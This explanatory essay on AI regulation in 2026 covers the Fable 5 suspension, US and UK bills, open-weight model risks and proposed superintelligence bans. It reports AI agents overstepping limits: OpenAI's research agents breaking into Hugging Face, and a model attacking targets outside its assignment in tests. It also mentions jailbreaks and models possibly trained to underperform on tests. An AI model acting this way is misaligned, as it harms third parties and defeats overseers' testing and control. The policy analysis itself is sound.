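A month before the Hugging Face break-in, the US government forced a frontier model off the market within hours, using a law that wasn't written for AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says an order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order invoked export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 was a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use.

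The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Few online services know their users' nationalities, so an order of this kind can easily lead to a shutdown for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationalities.

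Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found one. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

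In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side explained what had changed. OpenAI, meanwhile, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he disliked "the government picking the customers", as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports.

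The episode shows that a government can stop a hosted model quickly if the developer is within its reach and obeys. We can learn little from it about preventing loss of control, because the order kept foreigners from using a product, while American staff could have gone on running the same model inside the company. A similar order to OpenAI would not have kept its research agents off the internet in July.

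### The bills before Congress

The United States still has no federal law that sets safety duties for frontier developers. In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up government reviews of new models before release, but companies can decline to take part. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion that neither these reviews nor export controls address the larger danger of superintelligence. In September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. Trump has described his approach as encouraging "self-policing", according to the Associated Press.

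Several proposals would go further, and they differ most over who could stop a model and on what grounds. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could restrict the model's development or internal use as well as its release, so it could apply to a research model like the one behind the July break-in.

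Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been reworking the bill. Her version would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill with a much narrower power to intervene, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would review each large developer and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. To block a model, the department would have to show a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a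 biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the companies have disclosed caused harm on that scale. The draft's test concerns future risk, so the government wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe. But after the Hugging Face break-in, the government would have had to persuade a judge that the agents might soon do far more damage than they already had. If Anthropic's description of the Fable 5 jailbreak is accurate, its draft would have prevented the June order.

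In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would make developers design their models to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a way to shut their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Two other bills would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents.

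The hardest question in Congress may be whether a federal law should override state ones. Developers would prefer one set of rules to a different set in each state, and a model released in California is usually available in Ohio the same day. But states have passed safety laws and Congress has not, so a weak federal law that displaced them could leave the public with less protection. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal safety rules.

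The current proposals differ in which state laws they would override. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the core of SB 53. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules, which would become a minimum.

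The incoming Democratic majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate.

### The case for and against stronger powers

Britain has one of the world's leading government teams for testing AI, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but no law requires developers to cooperate with it. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which identified ten gaps in Britain's AI regulation, according to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL). Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. The state has no statutory power to examine models, and no independent body has to verify developers' safety claims.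 Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are too weak. Developers don't have to undergo an independently scrutinised safety assessment before deploying a high-risk system, or report incidents and near misses. No authority can halt unsafe development or deployment. The committee also found too little protection against models whose release can't be reversed, too few routes to compensation and too little protection for whistleblowers.

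The committee wants a new regulator that could pause risky training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept. The demand for reports of near misses addresses the main failure in the Hugging Face case, where weeks of warnings stayed inside OpenAI. Prime Minister Burnham has since proposed that developers report incidents and let independent experts assess them, but IBTimes UK describes these as proposals for international agreement at a summit in November 2027. His government has rejected a "kill switch" power, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

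Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model. They have good reason not to, since a disaster could ruin them, and they know their own systems better than any official does. But the MPs found that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees also described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from speaking up. A promise not to release an unsafe model also doesn't prevent damage before release, which OpenAI's model caused.

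Anthropic's objection to the Fable 5 order is harder to answer. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so it says new releases across the industry would essentially stop if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall. That is a strong argument against a vague power used in secret, but a much weaker one against a power with a published test, written reasons and a right of appeal. Anthropic also says governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. The remaining disagreement is over how much danger the government should have to prove.

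Some critics of the Fable 5 order argued instead that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Delay does have a downside, but nobody has shown that an interruption of less than three weeks changed who was ahead. OpenAI paused some of its own work and held back its Astra model after the July break-in, so at least one leading company has judged a delay worthwhile when it took the danger seriously.

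In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Fortune (2026) reported suspicions that the company wanted rules its competitors would struggle to afford. Large companies can absorb the cost of audits and lawyers more easily than small ones. SB 53 limits that problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the same limit would exempt a small company from those duties even if its model were just as dangerous.

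## What can a government do once a model's weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can delete its own copy and a court can order a website to do the same, but neither step removes the copies people have already downloaded. The developer also can't monitor or control how people use those copies, as it could if they accessed the model through its servers. Anyone with the weights and some technical skill can remove the model's safeguards.

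Copies are also hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, warns that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

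A government therefore has to do most of its work before release, and it may not have long.

### From January to August

The most capable models are usually closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

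Suppose a company releases a closed model in January that can break into well-defended networks. On these estimates, a model with the same ability could become available to download sometime between May and August. Running it would require expensive hardware at first, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. By the following January, a model with that ability might run on a gaming PC.

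Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on 28 August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.3. When Anthropic tested how well the two models could build attacks on browser software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the result. On Epoch's broader measure of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

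The true gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that American companies often take months to release a finished model, so comparing release dates makes Chinese developers look closer than they are. If the law required companies to report a dangerous ability when they first found it, defenders could also use the months before release to prepare.

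Defenders can fix a lot of software in four to seven months, especially if they have early access to the closed model. But they also have to get the fixes to users. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Biological defences take longer to build, and a legislature will rarely pass a new law in seven months. If politicians start drafting only after a dangerous ability appears, the weights of a model that has it will probably be public before they finish.

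### Testing, withholding and liability

A law could require developers to test an open-weight model before publishing it. Since users can remove the safeguards, the test should measure what the model can do without them. Even a good test can become outdated because people keep improving a model after its release.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it voluntarily held back the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. The delay gave some organisations a chance to fix flaws, but Anthropic later found that it could still bypass the model's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. A check before release matters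 most for open models, but the White House's voluntary reviews in the United States reportedly don't cover them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Testing achieves little unless someone can act on a bad result. A law could forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model above a set level of risk, while still letting them offer hosted access. This would do more than the other options here to keep a dangerous model out of circulation, but only if developers obeyed and officials set the level sensibly. The regulator that British MPs have proposed could delay or prohibit such a release. In the United States, a developer might argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, as programmers once argued about encryption software. Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled in *A First Amendment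 Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

Liability would let developers decide whether to release a model's weights but make them pay for foreseeable harm. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Under these rules, a manufacturer remains fully liable for harm from a defect even if someone else's actions contributed to the harm. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and a court would still have to decide whether a model that helps a criminal is defective.

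A victim of hacking would also find it difficult to prove which model the attacker used and that it made a difference. Liability could still make a wealthy company more careful, but it would have less effect on volunteers with no money, a foreign company that ignores the judgment, or anyone whose model causes more damage than they could pay for.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to build a model that never learned the dangerous material, so that removing its safeguards reveals little. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents relevant to biological weapons. A program searched for suspicious terms, and in one version a small AI model then checked part of the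 flagged text and put harmless documents back. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that served as a proxy for weapons knowledge. When the questions came without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They still did poorly on the biology questions after the researchers retrained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps.

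But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone gave it the text. An AI agent with web access might look up some of what its training left out, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. The models were also small, and answering questions is much easier than making a weapon.

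Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A model can be excellent at programming without training on what makes a virus more infectious, but finding a software flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it.

Later tests show that the usual safeguards are weak. In AISI's July tests, two open-weight models refused only occasionally. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the safeguards did not block hacking work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Filtering looks more promising, but the companies that said in 2025 that they filtered their data gave no precise details about what they had removed or how well the filtering worked. A law could require them to publish those details and let outsiders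 check the results.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act is more lenient towards open models unless they are very large. A developer that publishes its weights under a free licence, and doesn't charge for the model, can skip some of the technical paperwork other developers must prepare. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, whose developers have the same duties as developers of closed models. The Commission could order such a model off the EU market, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

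Some capable open models fall below this threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over half the threshold. The model scored almost as high as OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch's index, though GPT-5 may have used about 11 times as much computing power. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to identify the danger first, ideally before the developer publishes the weights.

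### The case for openness

Supporters of open models can point to large benefits, many of which AISI accepts. Users can run a model privately and adapt it, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Open models also create competition for the few companies that sell access to closed ones. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models, and the House committee found that low prices were one reason American companies chose them.

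Independence may be the strongest argument for open-weight models. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, customers around the world lost access overnight. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers would not lose access this way.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. The Next Web also quotes a critic who calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

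Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. A weaker model can add risk if it gives criminals a way to avoid monitoring. For example, CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model already available to the public. But Anthropic can watch for misuse of Opus 4.8 and close an account, while nobody can do this for a private copy of GLM-5.2.

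Comparing each new model only with the last open one can also mislead regulators over time, because every release may look like a small step even as the total danger grows. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but it could stop an American company from publishing a model no more dangerous than a Chinese one already online, which would protect almost nobody.

Attackers do use open models. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. We can't tell from this how many of the attacks would have failed without the model. The NCSC's finding that AI tools gave attackers no new abilities suggests that some would have succeeded anyway.

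### When the weights come from abroad

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), and neither Congress nor the EU can stop a company in China from publishing one. The House committee recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and the sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. This ban could protect the government from hidden faults in the models, but it wouldn't stop a hacker from using them.

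Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models of its own, and a bill in Congress would promote American ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A good American alternative might win over honest businesses, but criminals would still choose whichever model suited them best.

A government can make a published model harder to use by ordering websites in its own country to remove the weights and requiring cloud companies to check customers who rent powerful machines. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to Cornelißen, so few people can run it at home. If Epoch's one-year estimate holds, that obstacle won't last long.

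China's government has more influence over these releases than any other government. In October its commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have since reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The companies may have had commercial reasons too, but the timing suggests that even a draft rule can change what developers release when it comes from their own government. The government still can't recall models whose weights are already public, such as GLM-5.3.

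### Stolen weights

Weights can also become public without the developer's consent, through theft or leaks. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but others kept circulating.

A stolen frontier model could be more dangerous than one a company chose to publish. Defenders would lose the months they usually have between the release of a closed model and the release of an open equivalent, and the thief might get an internal version without the public version's safeguards. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep the weights to itself. That would limit the number of users, but it could also leave the developer and everyone else unaware of the danger.

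Security rules for weights would not be enough on their own, because others can also copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation). The House committee says federal investigations found that Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect American models' answers for this purpose. Anthropic introduced new protections against distillation in October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

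A government can require developers to protect their weights, as the EU does, and to report a theft quickly so that others can prepare. California's rule on critical safety incidents, in SB 53, requires developers to tell the state about the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

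## How would a law define the superhuman AI it forbids?

Regulators who rely on safety tests, access controls and limits on releasing weights assume that companies will keep building more capable models. Some campaigners and politicians want to ban the most capable ones outright, so they have to define in law a machine that may not exist yet. Drafters have defined it by the breadth of its abilities, the harm it could do, specific abilities such as hacking, or the amount of computing used to train it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, would be legal under some of these definitions and illegal under others.

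### From an open letter to a bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model at the time, so developers could guess which projects the letter covered. The letter also urged governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't quickly agree to one, but no government did so.

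Congress first had to consider a definition of superintelligence in September 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to government testing, but it would not ban superintelligence. Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. Officials would use the test results to advise Congress on what to do if superintelligence seemed likely, and nationalisation would be one of the options.

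The next month, the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The statement described superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than any of the bills discussed here sets.

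Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. It would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. Because it regulates construction, it doesn't need to define superintelligence. On 3 September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence itself, which made him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI released Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

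### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on a much larger group of "advanced" systems. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the head of the department would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy one that was not already public.

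After the pause, developers would have to submit a plan to the department before starting work on a model and get its approval before releasing the model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

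The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, includes any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, covers AI that "exceeds" people across most domains. Both also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

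The change matters because the earlier wording would have banned AGI. Under the later wording, a system that only equals people is not superintelligence.

It could still be illegal because the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill lists six such traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include getting around restrictions to hack computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

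Both versions of the bill are in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to make a ban a priority from their first day in control. Casar has suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could attract some Republicans. President Trump is unlikely to sign either. In September he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He appeared to use the word as a new name for AI in general.

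### Britain's version

The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, that defines superintelligence by its power over the state. Under the May 2026 text, a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed one could be imprisoned for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the court would normally order the model destroyed.

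The bill also restricts three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources.** The Home Secretary would have to list computing power as a precursor. Designated suppliers would record who received it, how much they received and, where known, what they wanted it for.
- **Skills.** These are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons, in each case with little human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against making a model materially better at any of them.
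- **Accelerants.** The only one named is automated AI research, and deliberately pursuing it would carry the same penalties as building superintelligence. Developers could still use AI in their research if a person approved its aims, designs and methods before each important stage.

Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models. The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the developer had broken no law. British MPs found in November that this power to halt dangerous work was missing.

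Parliament listed the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026. Bills that ministers don't introduce rarely become law without government support, and Andy Burnham's government has already rejected a "kill switch" power.

### Would GPT-6 Astra be illegal?

| Definition | Where it appears | GPT-6 Astra | Can a developer know before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
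| Breadth of ability | US ban; S. 2938 | Probably banned under the wording of 3 September; undecidable under that of 23 September | No |
| Power to cause a stated harm | US ban; British ban | Probably allowed in the United States; undecidable in Britain | No |
| Specific abilities | US and British rules on precursors | Probably banned in the United States; existing model allowed in Britain, but training to improve its hacking banned | Partly |
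| Training compute | US pause; S. 2938 testing duty | Almost certainly covered by the pause; unclear under S. 2938 | Yes |

**Breadth of ability.** Astra does extremely well on some difficult tests. QbitAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information the model works with.

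A court would have to decide which score to use. The 3 September summary supports using the higher one, because it included systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that it is. But a prosecutor relying on the earlier wording could quote OpenAI's president to support the case.

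The wording of 23 September makes the case harder to decide. Astra may exceed most people at mathematics and programming, but the sponsors don't specify in their description how to divide human thought into domains or whether to compare the model with an average adult or an expert. Two honest experts could therefore disagree about the same results.

S. 2938 is narrower because it covers only systems that meet all three of its tests. A system must work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The dispute over Astra's breadth would remain, but its consequences would be much smaller, since nobody would go to prison for building a system that met all three tests.

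A definition based on a system's **power to cause harm** comes closest to what supporters of a ban fear. No published result suggests that Astra could destroy or disempower humanity, so this part of the American definition probably wouldn't cover it. But failing a test wouldn't prove that a system lacked this ability, and nobody can safely test for it in full.

The British definition sets a lower bar, because a system could qualify by getting around the police or the intelligence services in a way that seriously damaged national security. A model that can break into government networks might qualify, but that would also depend on how well those networks were defended. The same model could therefore stop being a superintelligence in law once the government repaired its software.

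**Specific abilities.** The US rule on precursors is the most likely to ban Astra. OpenAI has classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. AISI tested an early version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The Next Web reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked software suppliers outside its assigned targets.

The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so OpenAI might argue that it doesn't "display" the trait. If a court agreed, one successful jailbreak could make a legal model illegal. If the court looked at the underlying ability instead, safeguards would make no difference. The ban on possession could then apply to anyone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

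Reason points out that the sponsors themselves make the case against existing models. They say in their press release that today's AI can hack computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the banned list. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's help with research explained most of the acceleration. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

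Under the British bill, having a precursor skill doesn't by itself make a model illegal, so OpenAI could keep offering Astra unless it met the definition of superintelligence. But the bill makes it a crime to help develop superintelligence, and it counts training designed to make a model materially better at hacking as such help. This ban would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have more reason to worry than OpenAI.

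OpenAI stopped publishing the training compute of its flagship models starting with GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so Astra almost certainly exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold that The Standard reports, though it may or may not exceed the 10²⁶ threshold in S. 2938. The pause alone would let OpenAI keep offering Astra because it is already public. But if "modify" includes safety work, OpenAI could not retrain the model to resist a newly discovered jailbreak.

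The pause would also miss capable models trained with less computing, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### What a developer can know in advance

A developer chooses how much computing to use, so it can tell before training whether it will cross a compute threshold. It is much less sure what the model will be able to do. Developers can forecast average performance from smaller models, but particular abilities still surprise them, as GLM-5.3's skill at finding security flaws surprised Z.ai.

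Developers can test a model during training, and a law could require them to stop training it if a test reached a set limit. This works for abilities that people can measure in a closed laboratory, such as writing attacks on browser software, but much less well for the power to overthrow a government. And if a test did reveal a superintelligence, the developer would already have built what the law was meant to prevent.

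The best reason to ban precursors is that it would let a government act while people were still in control. A model that can hack, deceive people and do AI research with little help may be a sign that something more dangerous is close. Deciding how early to act is difficult. Under the American bill, the government would act at the first sign of any listed trait, and Astra appears to have passed that point already.

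The British bill depends less on prediction. The government would prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data and not rewarding a model for behaviour that builds precursor skills, and a developer could check whether it had followed them. Ministers would have to tell Parliament what danger each precaution addressed and why they expected it to work, and review that assessment at least every six months. They might still struggle to write a rule that slowed progress in hacking but not in programming.

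### Prison for an ability nobody planned

Critics of the American bill object that its definitions are too vague for a criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Reason notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, though Casar pointed to the bill when an interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is a greater problem, because better memory, planning or programming could all lead to superintelligence, and so could much ordinary research.

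Congress could fix part of this problem by deleting the open-ended phrase, keeping the list, and telling the new department to publish a test and a pass mark for each trait. Developers would then know what to measure, though they might train models to do badly on the tests. The same approach wouldn't work for "exceeds human cognitive performance", because people disagree about what the phrase means as well as how to measure it.

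Reason also objects that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. A researcher whose model unexpectedly learned to design a virus would have a good defence, unless she kept the model after finding out. An executive who trained a more powerful successor to Astra could not plausibly claim that its ability to hack was unexpected.

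Under the British bill, a court would presume a serious risk if the work had made a model materially better at a precursor skill, but it would still have to find that the developer ignored the risk or took it when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. An employee would have a defence if they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The government would also have to create a scheme that lets people report accidental results without fear of prosecution. Without one, a researcher who found a forbidden ability would have a strong reason to delete the evidence.

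Sanders replies to critics that continuing development is more reckless. He told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. Some people in the industry agree. The Associated Press quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supports the bill because superintelligence could go either "extremely right or extremely wrong". Their argument supports strict penalties for taking a known risk, but it doesn't help a developer work out which systems the bill would forbid.

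### What a ban would cost

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has expressed excitement about possible medical breakthroughs. The compute threshold partly supports his claim, since many specialised scientific models use far less than 10²⁵ operations. But according to Reason's account of the text, the list of precursors does not have the same limit. A small model that helps design vaccines might also help someone design a biological weapon, so it could be illegal however little computing it took to train.

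The British bill has a similar problem with security tools. Companies pay experts to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A firm that trained an AI model to do this work better and with little supervision would be improving a precursor skill, and under the bill, good intentions are no defence. The bill might deny defenders better tools without stopping foreign attackers from using their own.

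Rival countries present a harder problem. Trump has said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and even some people who fear superintelligence hesitate to have the United States stop alone. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal. Casar acknowledges that some people object to a pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the United States to seek agreements and to use export controls to hold back other countries.

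The objection is weaker for superintelligence than for its precursors. If nobody could control a superintelligent system, the first country to build one would not gain a useful weapon, so a country that refused to build one would give up little. But a model merely very good at hacking would be valuable to an army or intelligence service that could control it. The British bill would bind the government as well as companies, so Britain's intelligence agencies could not train a better hacking model in response to a rival's.

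## Could a government forbid conscious AI?

A ban on superintelligence would not cover a less intelligent machine that can suffer, so a government might ban conscious AI separately. Surveys suggest that most Americans would support such a ban. But a court would have to decide whether a particular machine has experiences, and scientists disagree about how to tell. Lawmakers could instead target something easier to observe, such as a developer's goals or how a chatbot behaves, though any such law would miss some conscious machines.

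### Metzinger's case for a moratorium

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues as follows:

1. Any being that can suffer deserves moral consideration, however intelligent it is and whatever its body consists of.
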